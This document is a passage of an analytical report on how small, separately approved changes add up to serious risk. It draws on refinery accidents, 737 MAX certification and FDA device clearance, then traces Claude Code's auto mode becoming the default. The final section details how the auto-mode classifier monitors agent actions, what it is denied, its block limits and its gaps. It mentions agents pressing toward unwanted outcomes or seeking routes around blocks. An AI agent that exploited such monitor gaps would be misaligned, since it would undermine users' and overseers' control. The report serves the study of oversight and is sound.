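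The investigators found that Mobil could have managed any one of the changes alone, but had no effective process for identifying the harmful consequences of all of them together. This strongly supports the claim that a series of reviews can miss the combined effect of the changes they approve. There is also some evidence that the changes interacted. In September 1998, the refinery had raised the dose to 40 millilitres a minute while making aviation fuel, and no widespread contamination followed. The ATSB inferred that other conditions in the unit must have been different in 1999. However, the high dose lasted about a week in 1998, compared with almost six weeks in 1999. The investigators also thought that rainwater entering the storage tanks in 1998 might have washed out any ethylene diamine by accident, in which case the refinery had been relying on a safeguard that nobody knew about.

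A cumulative review might not have caught the problem. Mobil's hazard studies covered explosions, toxic releases and injuries to workers, and rated the caustic pumps as low risk. The ATSB doubted that the formal procedure would have identified Neutramine D as a hazard even if it had existed in 1991. Reviewers who compared the whole unit with its condition ten years earlier might still have asked only whether it could explode. Similarly, a cumulative review of an AI agent that measured only its ability to help build weapons would miss the risk of payment fraud.

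The regulators' decisions also built on one another. Australia's civil aviation authority stopped auditing fuel distribution in 1991, partly because a defence agency was already auditing the fuel makers. When the defence agency stopped its audits in 1998, the aviation authority changed nothing in response. The office assistant's reviewers relied on the permission prompt in much the same way.

Many of the events at Altona were breakdowns rather than decisions. Over the same months, an acid analyser failed repeatedly, a drier worked intermittently, and a corrosion probe had stopped working. The contractor reported the dead probe in September, October and November, each time noting that a replacement had already been requested. An AI developer's releases would rarely coincide with so many equipment failures. The closest parallel to those releases is the decisions to lower the flow, use the smaller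 pump and raise the dose, because each was a sensible response to the situation the previous one had created.

### The Grangemouth refinery fire of 2000

*Learning from creeping changes* (Gyenes, 2020) describes a slower case, a fire at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland on 10 June 2000. In the 1950s, workers had incorrectly fitted a T-shaped pipe connection at the base of a distillation column, and insulation then hid it. The company later altered the pipework and removed a valve, which left the connection without enough support. From 1996 the unit ran unreliably, so staff stopped and restarted it more often, and each restart stressed the metal further. In the 11 weeks before the fire they attempted 19 start-ups, of which 7 succeeded. The connection cracked from fatigue and released a cloud of vapour, which caught fire. The workers escaped unhurt.

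Gyenes thinks the failure probably required the combination of the faulty fitting, the missing support and the repeated restarts. In the previous section's terms, the risks multiplied, though nobody has the numbers to prove it. The company had also reviewed the whole unit fairly recently. The 1997/98 revision of its safety report concluded that the controls were adequate to prevent a major accident, but it did not reflect the unit's actual condition. A review of the whole system can therefore fail if it relies on documents that no longer match the system.

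### Two theories of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described work as having three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary. When a system has several layers of protection, weakening one usually has no visible effect, so the boundary is hard to see until someone crosses it.

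Rasmussen's theory predicts that an organisation will move in a consistent direction even if everyone behaves reasonably, and that it will use up an added safety margin unless people can see where the boundary is. The Altona refinery fits this fairly well. Its manual required a shutdown if caustic circulation stopped, but gave no instructions for a flow that had only fallen below the alarm limit. A manager considered it desirable to keep the unit running, and staff did so at these low flows. Applied to AI agents, the theory suggests that a better automated check may lead developers to grant wider permissions until they have used up much of the extra safety.

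The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a different explanation by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In what she calls the normalization of deviance, people come to regard a departure from the expected standard as normal after they see that nothing terrible happens. Goff and colleagues find the same pattern in the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Fuel leaks across the fleet had risen fourfold since 1983, to about 40 a year. Nobody had analysed the trend, and people had come to see leaks on large old aircraft as inevitable. The engineer at Altona reasoned in a comparable way, accepting the higher dose partly because the refinery had used similar doses before.

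The drift Rasmussen describes requires pressure to reduce costs or effort, but it can happen without any warning signs. The drift Vaughan describes requires warning signs that people learn to accept, and it could continue after the pressure eases. A reviewer applying Rasmussen's account to an AI company would therefore examine what customers and managers reward, such as agents that interrupt less often. A reviewer applying Vaughan's would examine how the company's description of a known fault changes over time, for example from a reason to delay a release to an accepted limitation.

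### How hindsight weakens the evidence

Both theories are easier to apply after an accident than before one. An investigator who knows the outcome can identify the changes that led to it and overlook many others. The ATSB says that continual maintenance and adjustment were normal at Altona and that component failures were not unusual. Its chronology covers the months before the contamination, so it cannot show how many similar runs of faults and workarounds ended harmlessly. The bureau's executive director, quoted in ATSB's *Release of investigation report on contaminated aviation gasoline* (2001), called the scale of the event unprecedented anywhere in the world. Other refineries also change constantly, so most sequences of small changes presumably do not end this way.

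Creeping change is also a rather loose concept. Gyenes counts a recent change of ownership and the rotation of crews as creeping changes in the case of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow door open. Almost any organisation has recently been through something comparable. Similarly, the IChemE Safety Centre's *Key lessons from incidents relating to creeping changes* (2019) asserts, citing the engineer Nancy Leveson, that most incidents result from a migration towards higher risk. To test this, researchers would need to count changes the same way at plants that had accidents and at similar plants that did not.

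The investigations therefore show that separately acceptable changes can combine into a serious failure, and that competent people can miss this. They are much weaker evidence of how likely this is for any given series of changes. Hindsight distorts findings about procedure less. For example, investigators can check Mobil's records to see whether it had a process for assessing cumulative effects, and the answer would have been the same if no aircraft had lost power.

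### Remedies and what is known of their effect

The oldest remedy is a periodic review of the whole process. The OSHA standard that governs individual changes also requires a hazard analysis of each covered process, which a team must update and revalidate at least every five years so that it matches the current plant. This is closer to a cumulative review than management of change is, but the standard does not require the team to measure how far the plant has moved from its original design.

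Goff and colleagues proposed a hazard study for creeping change. A team uses a list of keywords to prompt ideas about what may have changed, such as the condition of equipment, the skills of the workforce or the way people follow procedures. It then ranks the possible changes by risk and decides which ones to monitor or correct. The method was still in development in 2015. Gyenes reports that the Energy Institute, a professional body, has since published a version of such a study. Goff and colleagues also recommend audits by outsiders, since people who work at a site every day may have stopped noticing its faults.

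A third approach is to track leading metrics, measurements meant to show trouble before an accident. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recommends 21 of them. They include the number of temporary operating procedures in force, the number of unfinished changes to safety-critical equipment, and how often a safety system has to act. Counts like these could have revealed the situation at Altona, because they add up across separate decisions. An AI company could similarly count the permissions it has granted since the last full review, or the safeguards it has temporarily switched off.

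There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Goff and colleagues do not report accident rates before and after their proposed remedies. Gyenes applies the metrics to two past accidents and shows which ones might have given a warning, but this analysis has the benefit of hindsight and does not show how many false alarms they would produce at a safe plant. The five-year rule has been in force since the 1990s, and it did not prevent the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. According to Goff and colleagues, the refinery had for 30 years placed temporary trailers near hazardous equipment during maintenance. Its policy allowed this case by case after a risk assessment, and the assessment was flawed. One accident does not show that periodic reviews are useless, since they may have prevented others.

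Formal certification is weak evidence of safety too. Altona's quality system held ISO 9002 accreditation when the refinery shipped the contaminated fuel. An auditor renewed the accreditation in October 2000 and noted no non-conformances. In September 2001, the ATSB was still asking Mobil for evidence that it had made the improvements it described.

### What carries over to software

Unlike corrosion in a refinery, an increase in an AI agent's autonomy normally has a release date, a description and someone who approved it, so a developer can list every increase since version 1. This makes a cumulative review easier, and a failure to hold one harder to excuse. But an agent's surroundings can change without a release. Users may become less careful about what they approve, or connect the agent to more sensitive files, and the supplier of an outside tool may change what the tool does. The developer's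 list would include none of these changes, so a review also needs to look at how people actually use the product, much as Grangemouth needed an inspection of the pipe as well as the drawings.

Reviews of AI agents would have to be much more frequent than every five years. At Altona, the decisive changes fell within about three months, and a five-yearly review could easily have missed all of them. A company that updates an agent every few weeks would make dozens of changes in five years. Scheduling reviews by the number or size of the changes would make more sense, for example with a full review after every third increase in autonomy.

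Software changes are also easier to reverse. A developer can often restore the previous version within hours, and can run an old version beside the new one to compare them, which is impossible with a worn pump. But reversing a change does not always undo its effects. Mobil traced and recalled its contaminated fuel, but fresh fuel did not flush out the deposits left in aircraft. Planes stayed on the ground until they had been cleaned and tested, or shown never to have used the bad fuel. Restoring version 4 of the office assistant would bring back the permission prompt, but it would not recover a payment or remove a false bank account number from the stored notes.

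The ATSB also pointed out that a second engine gives no protection against bad fuel, because both engines use the same supply. A faulty update to an agent can likewise reach every customer at about the same time, including customers who run several copies to check one another's work. Releasing the update to a small group first would limit the damage if the fault appeared before the wider release. At Altona, the first batch in the ATSB's chronology passed its tests on 19 November, and nearly four weeks went by before a workshop told Mobil about clogged fuel pumps.

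## Certification records: aircraft and medical devices approved by comparison with a predecessor

For decades, US regulators have approved aircraft and medical devices by comparing them with earlier products. Their records show what happens when this kind of review continues through many generations of a product, and how regulators tried to stop small changes from adding up.

### How a new aircraft keeps old rules

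Before airlines can fly a new aircraft model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the airworthiness rules. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can usually apply to amend the existing certificate instead of applying for a new one. The modified aircraft is called a derivative.

Section 21.101 of the aviation regulations, known as the changed product rule, determines which rules a derivative must meet. The current text appears in the online federal code, as the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*. The manufacturer must show that the change, and the areas it affects, comply with the rules in force on the date of application. It may use an older version of a rule in three cases:

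1. The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
2. The FAA finds that the change does not affect the part in question.
3. Meeting the newer rule would add little to safety or would be impractical.

The older version of a rule generally cannot predate the one in the existing certificate. But if the same exception applies each time, a part can stay under its original rules through successive derivatives. A manufacturer needs a new certificate only if a change is so extensive that it requires "a substantially complete investigation of compliance", according to the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

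When the FAA decides whether a design change is significant, it considers the change in the context of all previous relevant design changes. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. However, this decision determines only which version of the rules applies, and does not require anyone to estimate the total risk the changes have added.

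An older version of the FAA's rule on changed products, reproduced in *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), let manufacturers choose between the rules in the original certificate and the current ones. The FAA tightened the rule in 2000, and *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) cited a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes. The new rule required manufacturers to show that the "changed product" met the standards, which sounds like a review of the whole aircraft. In 2012 the FAA replaced "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change". *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the FAA had never intended the rule to require recertifying the entire product, and that the new wording matched what certifiers had always done.

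### How MCAS grew during development

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in December 1967. The 737 MAX, certified in March 2017, was its 12th derivative, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines, which it had to mount further forward and higher on the wings to keep them clear of the ground. This changed the aerodynamics, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to bring the handling within the rules. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

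Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a military tanker. On the MAX, it first intended the system only for high-speed manoeuvres such as tightening turns. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft behaved unacceptably when close to a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit for one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

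After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, the FAA asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traced the revisions to MCAS's software requirements. Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C, under which MCAS operated only at high speed. Revision D extended it to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. According to the House committee's report, Revision C dates from October 2015 and Revision E from July 2016, so MCAS had changed beyond what its last documented assessment covered within nine months.

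| Assessment | What it covered | What Boeing did as MCAS changed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment of MCAS | High speeds only | Left it alone, because it considered high speed the critical case |
| Analysis of angle-of-attack failures | One sensor lost and the other giving false readings | Left it alone, because it already rated this case catastrophic |
| Pilots' response to a false reading | Earlier aircraft without MCAS | Carried the assumptions over without formally validating them |
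| Repeated activation | Pilots correcting the aircraft's trim after each activation | Concluded that several activations were no worse than one |

The second row shows how a worst-case analysis can miss a new danger. Because Boeing had analysed a double failure, it did not separately examine what would happen if one sensor gave a false reading and the other worked. A single false reading could confuse the pilots even before MCAS was added, and afterwards it could also cause the system to push the nose down.

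Several of these judgements depended on how quickly pilots would react. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or just over 1 degree in four seconds, and Boeing assumed pilots could cope with this. But the House committee found that in a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. In that time, the later version of MCAS could have moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing recorded the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it had shared the result with the FAA.

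### What the investigators blamed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. The process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, how systems worked together, or human factors. Boeing's submissions showed separately that each change complied with the relevant regulation. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that FAA guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to existing models.

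The clearest example is the angle-of-attack sensors, which fell outside the review because Boeing had not changed them from the previous 737 and none of its changes affected them. But the sensors affected MCAS, and both crashes appear to have involved the two interacting. Members of the panel recommended that reviews also cover areas "affecting a change", and that certifiers assume a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. Likewise, a review of version 5 of the office assistant that covered only the change and the areas it affected might have skipped the payment tool, which was unchanged but made auto-approval dangerous.

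The panel also criticised the guidance on when a manufacturer needs a new certificate. The guidance concentrated on large structural changes and did not count changes in software or in the crew's role as substantial. A manufacturer could therefore transfer a task from the pilots to the software, the kind of change that matters most in an AI agent, without coming any closer to a full review.

However, marginal review was only one of the causes. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the inspector general found Boeing had not submitted certification documents on MCAS's greater power to lower the nose. Courthouse News reported, from the same investigation, that the engineers responsible for certification did not know about the changes, although government staff involved in flight testing did. The FAA had also delegated much of the work to a unit of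 about 1,500 people within Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers.

The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. If so, a well-informed review of only the latest changes might have prevented the crashes, without any comparison with the original 737 from 1967. The MAX is therefore strong evidence that a manufacturer can follow the rules and still leave an important interaction unexamined, but weaker evidence that only a cumulative review could have found the fault.

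Reform has been slow. In 2021 the inspector general recommended that the FAA update the changed product rule, and the recommendation was still open in June 2026. In April 2024 the FAA set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, whose *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026) appeared more than seven years after the second crash. The committee's tasks under the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026) still include evaluating whether new rulemaking is needed.

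### Medical devices and chains of predecessors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk medical devices under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Most devices in the highest risk class go through a separate process, in which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical trials.

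The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. Some chains lead back to products sold before the law took effect in 1976, which the FDA had never assessed. A chain of devices may therefore have no equivalent of the placebo comparison that begins a series of drug trials. A device remains available as a predicate after its manufacturer stops selling it, unless the FDA removed it from the market or a court found that it broke the law.

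*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the predicates of a hip implant, meaning the earlier devices on which its clearance rested. The FDA cleared the implant without requiring a clinical trial, and the manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. The implant's family tree of 95 devices goes back more than five decades, to metal hips from before 1976. Each comparison may have been reasonable, but together they connected a modern product to designs that surgeons had largely abandoned.

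The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) process. The institute's 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that 510(k) clearance generally does not establish that a device is safe and effective, because it shows only that the device is similar to one that may never have met that standard. The committee thought this flaw could not be fixed while substantial equivalence remained the test, and recommended a new system. It did not claim that the devices on the market were unsafe, and it lacked the data to say how safe they were. The FDA kept the 510(k) process and made smaller reforms.

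Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues looked for a connection between predicates and later failures in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023). They studied 156 devices that had entered the market through 510(k) and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious type of recall, for faults that could cause serious injury or death. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates themselves, supporting 265 later clearances, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

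The study began with recalled devices, so these percentages alone cannot show that faults pass from predicates to later devices. The researchers also compared recalled predicates with matched predicates that had no Class I recall. Devices cleared on the basis of a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall later (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 8.9). Some of this difference may arise because certain kinds of device, such as ventilators, are dangerous whenever they fail, and matching may not have fully removed this effect. The study supports the view that related devices tend to share risk, but it does not show that each generation is worse than the last.

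### Changes to a device that the FDA has already cleared

Manufacturers often modify a device after the FDA clears it. They need a new 510(k) only if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. Manufacturers decide this themselves. Without a further rule, a company could make twenty small changes, compare each version only with the previous one, and never submit a new 510(k).

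The FDA addressed this in its 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*. A manufacturer should compare the modified device with its own device as most recently cleared, and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since that clearance. If it makes several changes at once, it should assess them separately and together. For example, if the FDA cleared version 1 and the manufacturer decided that versions 2, 3 and 4 needed no submission, it should compare version 5 with version 1. The office assistant's developer could adopt this rule without any new technology.

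The reference version stays fixed only until the next clearance. Version 5 becomes the reference once the FDA clears it, so version 9 no longer has to be compared with version 1. The formula for compounding risk still applies, but n is now the number of clearances instead of releases. Rare clearances slow the drift considerably but do not cap it. The guidance is also not legally binding, and the manufacturer still decides whether the accumulated changes are significant.

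### Changes approved in advance

Developers of AI-enabled devices may want to retrain their models often, and a new submission each time would be slow. Since a change in the law in 2022, they can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The developer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission. The FDA published its final guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

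1. A description of the planned modifications. For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, this might include retraining the model to work with another brand of scanner.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each modification, with the results it must achieve. The stroke software might have to detect at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of scans.
3. An impact assessment of the benefits and risks. It should compare the device with each modification to the device without any, explain how one modification affects another, and consider the collective impact of them all.

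The third part requires a cumulative review of the changes before they happen. If the office assistant's developer had needed such a plan for version 1, it would have had to list memory, background execution, wider tools and auto-approval, and consider them together. The law also prevents chains from growing through changes the FDA has reviewed only in advance. Another company using the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, not with one later modified under the plan.

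A plan limits the combined effect of the changes only if its tests hold every version to a fixed standard. A requirement to detect at least 90% of strokes applies however many times the developer retrains the model, whereas a requirement to perform no more than two percentage points worse than the previous version would allow steady decline. The guidance recommends a limited number of specific modifications but sets no general ceiling on their combined risk. The impact assessment is also a forecast, made before anyone has used the modified device. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider planned for in the initial assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

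### The case for comparing with a predecessor

Wide use tests a product in ways that no laboratory can match. Boeing had delivered thousands of 737s by the time it announced the MAX, and airlines had found many of the faults that only appear in service. An entirely new design has no such record. Boeing's 787 was a new design, and regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Investigators then found inadequate FAA oversight and flawed safety assumptions at Boeing, much as they later did with the MAX. Reviewing a whole new design therefore doesn't guarantee that regulators will avoid the errors that people attribute to reviewing only the changes.

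Aviation's overall record also supports the existing process. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that airlines worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years before its report. Many airliners are derivatives, so this record would be hard to explain if comparison with a predecessor regularly hid serious dangers. But the record reflects the whole aviation system, including trained pilots, maintenance and the investigation of every serious accident, and AI agents have much less of this kind of support.

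Experience with an old product is useful only where it applies to the new one. Boeing justified some exceptions from newer rules partly by arguing that differences between the MAX and its predecessor could confuse pilots. It assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the earlier model. However, some airlines, including Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737 model, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot.

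Cost is also a reasonable argument for approval by comparison. If every improvement required a complete new certification, manufacturers would make fewer improvements, including ones that make products safer. The FAA still gives weight to this argument, and its *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization* (2026) proposes to reduce the time and cost of certifying new and changed aircraft while maintaining or increasing safety.

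The same savings give a manufacturer a reason to make a change look small. Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing made avoiding that requirement a design objective and later removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual. An AI company whose customers have integrated its agent into their work would face similar pressure to present a new version as a minor update.

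As with the plant accidents, investigations of failed products cannot show how often reviews of this kind go wrong. No international panel examined the 11 earlier derivatives of the 737 in the same detail. Some of them may also have gone into service with safety assessments that did not match the final design, and caused no harm. Researchers could estimate how common this is by checking, in a random sample of approved derivatives and devices, whether the last safety assessment covered the version customers received.

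## Release histories: autonomy features from opt-in preview to default setting

AI agents have no public certification records like those for aircraft, but companies announce new features, document their settings and publish changelogs (dated lists of what each update changed). Outsiders can use these sources to work out when a feature appeared, who had it switched on, how quickly that changed and what reasons the company gave. The sources cannot show what the company's reviewers discussed or whether the product became more dangerous.

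Anthropic (2026) lists changes to Claude Code, its programming agent, for almost every working day, including many that affect when the agent needs a person's approval.

### Five stages

A feature that removes a person's approval can reach users in five stages:

1. Hidden or warning-labelled option. Users have to find it, and its name or description discourages them from using it.
2. Opt-in preview. The company describes the feature as unfinished and lets some customers switch it on.
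3. General opt-in. Anyone can switch the feature on, but nothing changes for people who do not.
4. Invitation to switch. The product itself suggests the feature, for example while the user is answering a permission prompt.
5. Default-on. The feature is active unless the user or an administrator turns it off.

Over these stages, the effort of changing the setting shifts from people who want the feature to people who do not. The technology can stay the same throughout, so a review limited to new capabilities may not cover the change to default, although that step usually affects the most people. Features can skip stages or reach different customers at different times.

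### From warning label to default

Claude Code originally prompted users to approve every file change and shell command (an instruction to the operating system, such as deleting a folder or starting a program). Users who found this tiresome had several alternatives. Accept-edits mode lets the agent change files in the user's project without approval. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but laborious, because users have to configure it for each new capability. Another option, --dangerously-skip-permissions, turns off the prompts, which Anthropic considered unsafe in most situations.

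Auto mode, in which an automated check approves or blocks actions, began in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, who had to enable it with a command. Anthropic left it off by default in the desktop app. In early June, it became available to customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud services, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). Anthropic made it the default in August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

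| Date in 2026 | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| March | Research preview on the Team plan | Opt-in preview |
| 1–5 June | Auto mode opens on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Opt-in, behind a special setting |
| 11 July | Customers of those services no longer need the special setting | General opt-in |
| 14 August | New sessions on individual and Team plans start in auto mode | Default-on |
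| 26 August | Prompts for shell commands offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Invitation to switch |
| 25–28 September | New interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan and cloud service | Default-on |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces the same default for most Claude apps on individual and Team plans, starting the following week | Default-on, announced |

For Team customers, auto mode went from preview to default in about five months. For customers of the cloud services, it became the default less than four months after they first got access.

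The stages did not always come in order. On individual and Team plans, the invitation in permission prompts arrived after auto mode had become the default, so it mainly reached people who had kept the prompts. Enterprise customers saw it about a month before their default changed. Claude Code also asked some users once whether they wanted to make auto mode their default. On 28 August Anthropic delayed this question until the user had finished typing, so that users could not answer it by accident when they pressed Enter to send a message.

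OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, had a similar pair of settings by July 2026. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, an outside company compared auto mode with Codex's Auto-review, and the mode that skips all checks with Codex's Full Access. At least two large developers were therefore offering automated review of an agent's actions. The comparison does not show that OpenAI followed the same stages or made Auto-review its default.

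### How auto mode decides

The August announcement describes auto mode as sending each tool call to the classifier, which is a second AI model. In practice, many calls never reach it. Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order of decisions, with some exceptions at each step:

1. The user's own rules come first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules that are broad enough to allow almost anything, such as permission to run any Python program.
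2. Claude Code approves actions that only read information, and changes to files in the folder where the user is working. Certain sensitive files are excluded.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude learns the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that the agent could not use them to sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results so that hostile text on a web page could not influence the classifier directly. This leaves the classifier with less information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name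 or invented it. A separate program scans incoming text and warns the agent when something looks like an attempt to hijack it.

In the original design, the classifier first made a quick yes-or-no judgement that leaned towards blocking, then reasoned more carefully about anything it had flagged. Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer and the deletion is irreversible.

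Other actions blocked by default include deleting cloud storage in bulk, releasing software to customers and approving the agent's own code changes. Users can authorise many of these by naming the specific action, but a general remark such as "you can force-push" is not enough. Anthropic designed the classifier to always block some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside address. For these, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

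After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. The user cannot change these limits. But approving the next prompted action resumes auto mode, so manual approval may last for only one decision.

When a script starts Claude Code in a non-interactive run, there is usually nobody to prompt. Originally, the run ended when it reached either limit. Anthropic described the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards an outcome the user would not want. Under the current rules, the action is still blocked, but the agent keeps working. This increases the agent's autonomy, though a reviewer could easily take it for a fix that stops long jobs from failing.

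The list of blocked actions has become stricter in some respects and more permissive in others. The original design had more than twenty rules and gave pushing code directly to a project's main branch as an example of a blocked action. The current list has more than forty entries, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Auto mode now allows the agent to push to any branch of the project it is working on, including the main one, but still checks for leaked secrets and other dangerous content. A reviewer who only counted the rules would conclude that auto mode had become stricter and miss that it had become more permissive about one of the most consequential things a programming agent does.

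### Who kept permission prompts

Anthropic started new sessions in auto mode, with a notice, if nobody had set a starting mode. If a user had set a different mode, it stayed in place, and declining the one-time question left it unchanged. Settings chosen by a Team administrator also stayed. The documentation gives no end date for these exceptions, so people can apparently keep permission prompts for as long as they like.

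However, users who liked the prompts had little reason to set them explicitly, because they were already the default. Anthropic's rule switched these users to the new default along with those who had no preference. They could switch back with a keyboard shortcut, or permanently by editing a file. The old mode was called "default" until 3 July, when Anthropic renamed it "Manual". In the settings file, "default" still selects Manual mode rather than the new default, although users can now write "manual" instead.

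Enterprise customers and developers who pay for Claude through its API kept the old default for about six weeks longer. In August, Anthropic said it would give their administrators time to review the change and planned to extend the new default to them within about a month. It did so in late September. By November, their interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code started in auto mode, with some exceptions. Administrators can set another mode or disable auto mode, and some older models do not support it. Sessions at organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode.

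The October announcement again has a separate provision for Enterprise customers, whose administrators will get an email before auto mode becomes the default in the other Claude apps. An Enterprise customer could therefore have auto mode as the default in Claude Code while its other Claude apps still ask for approval.

### What Anthropic compared auto mode with

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it compared the feature mainly with skipping all checks. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that the assessment depends heavily on this baseline. Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully checked every action. The company intended it for the first group, and for tasks where careful checking was not worth the effort.

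By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through permission prompts. It argued that most people approve almost everything, that auto mode did at least as well as manual approval in all the company's tests, and that Claude could work longer without interruption. It also stopped charging customers on individual and Team plans for the classifier's work, which removed a reason to stay in Manual mode.

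This is some evidence against the claim that developers compare a new version only with the one just before it, because Anthropic used Claude Code's original default, manual approval, as its reference point. But it compared two ways of approving actions, not the whole product with an earlier version. The real sessions it analysed were from May and June, and the outside company tested versions that were current on 17 July, so neither could cover features that Anthropic added later.

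Each time the default is extended, the existing evidence also has to apply to a wider range of uses. In October, Anthropic reported that it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but noted that the published data was specific to Claude Code. An agent that handles email or documents may face different attacks and make different mistakes from one that writes software. Anthropic may have tested for these differences privately.

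In March, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. In its August announcement, the company instead recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Changes that restored approval or added limits

On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for non-interactive Claude Code runs by customers who used other companies' cloud services or had turned off the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. It reversed the change on 16 October. From version 2.1.302, non-interactive runs start in Manual mode by default. Because nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses actions that need approval unless the user has allowed them in advance or supplied a program to decide. Anthropic gave no reason for the reversal in its changelog.

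Several other changes made Claude Code more cautious. In June, accept-edits mode began to ask before writing files that can run code, including those the computer runs whenever a user opens a terminal (Anthropic, 2026). On 1 September, auto mode gained a rule against fetching a cloud server's own login credentials and a one-time prompt before the agent reads a file outside the user's working folders. That day, Claude Code also stopped letting a settings file inside a project switch off all the prompts, so a project downloaded from someone else cannot do this without the user noticing.

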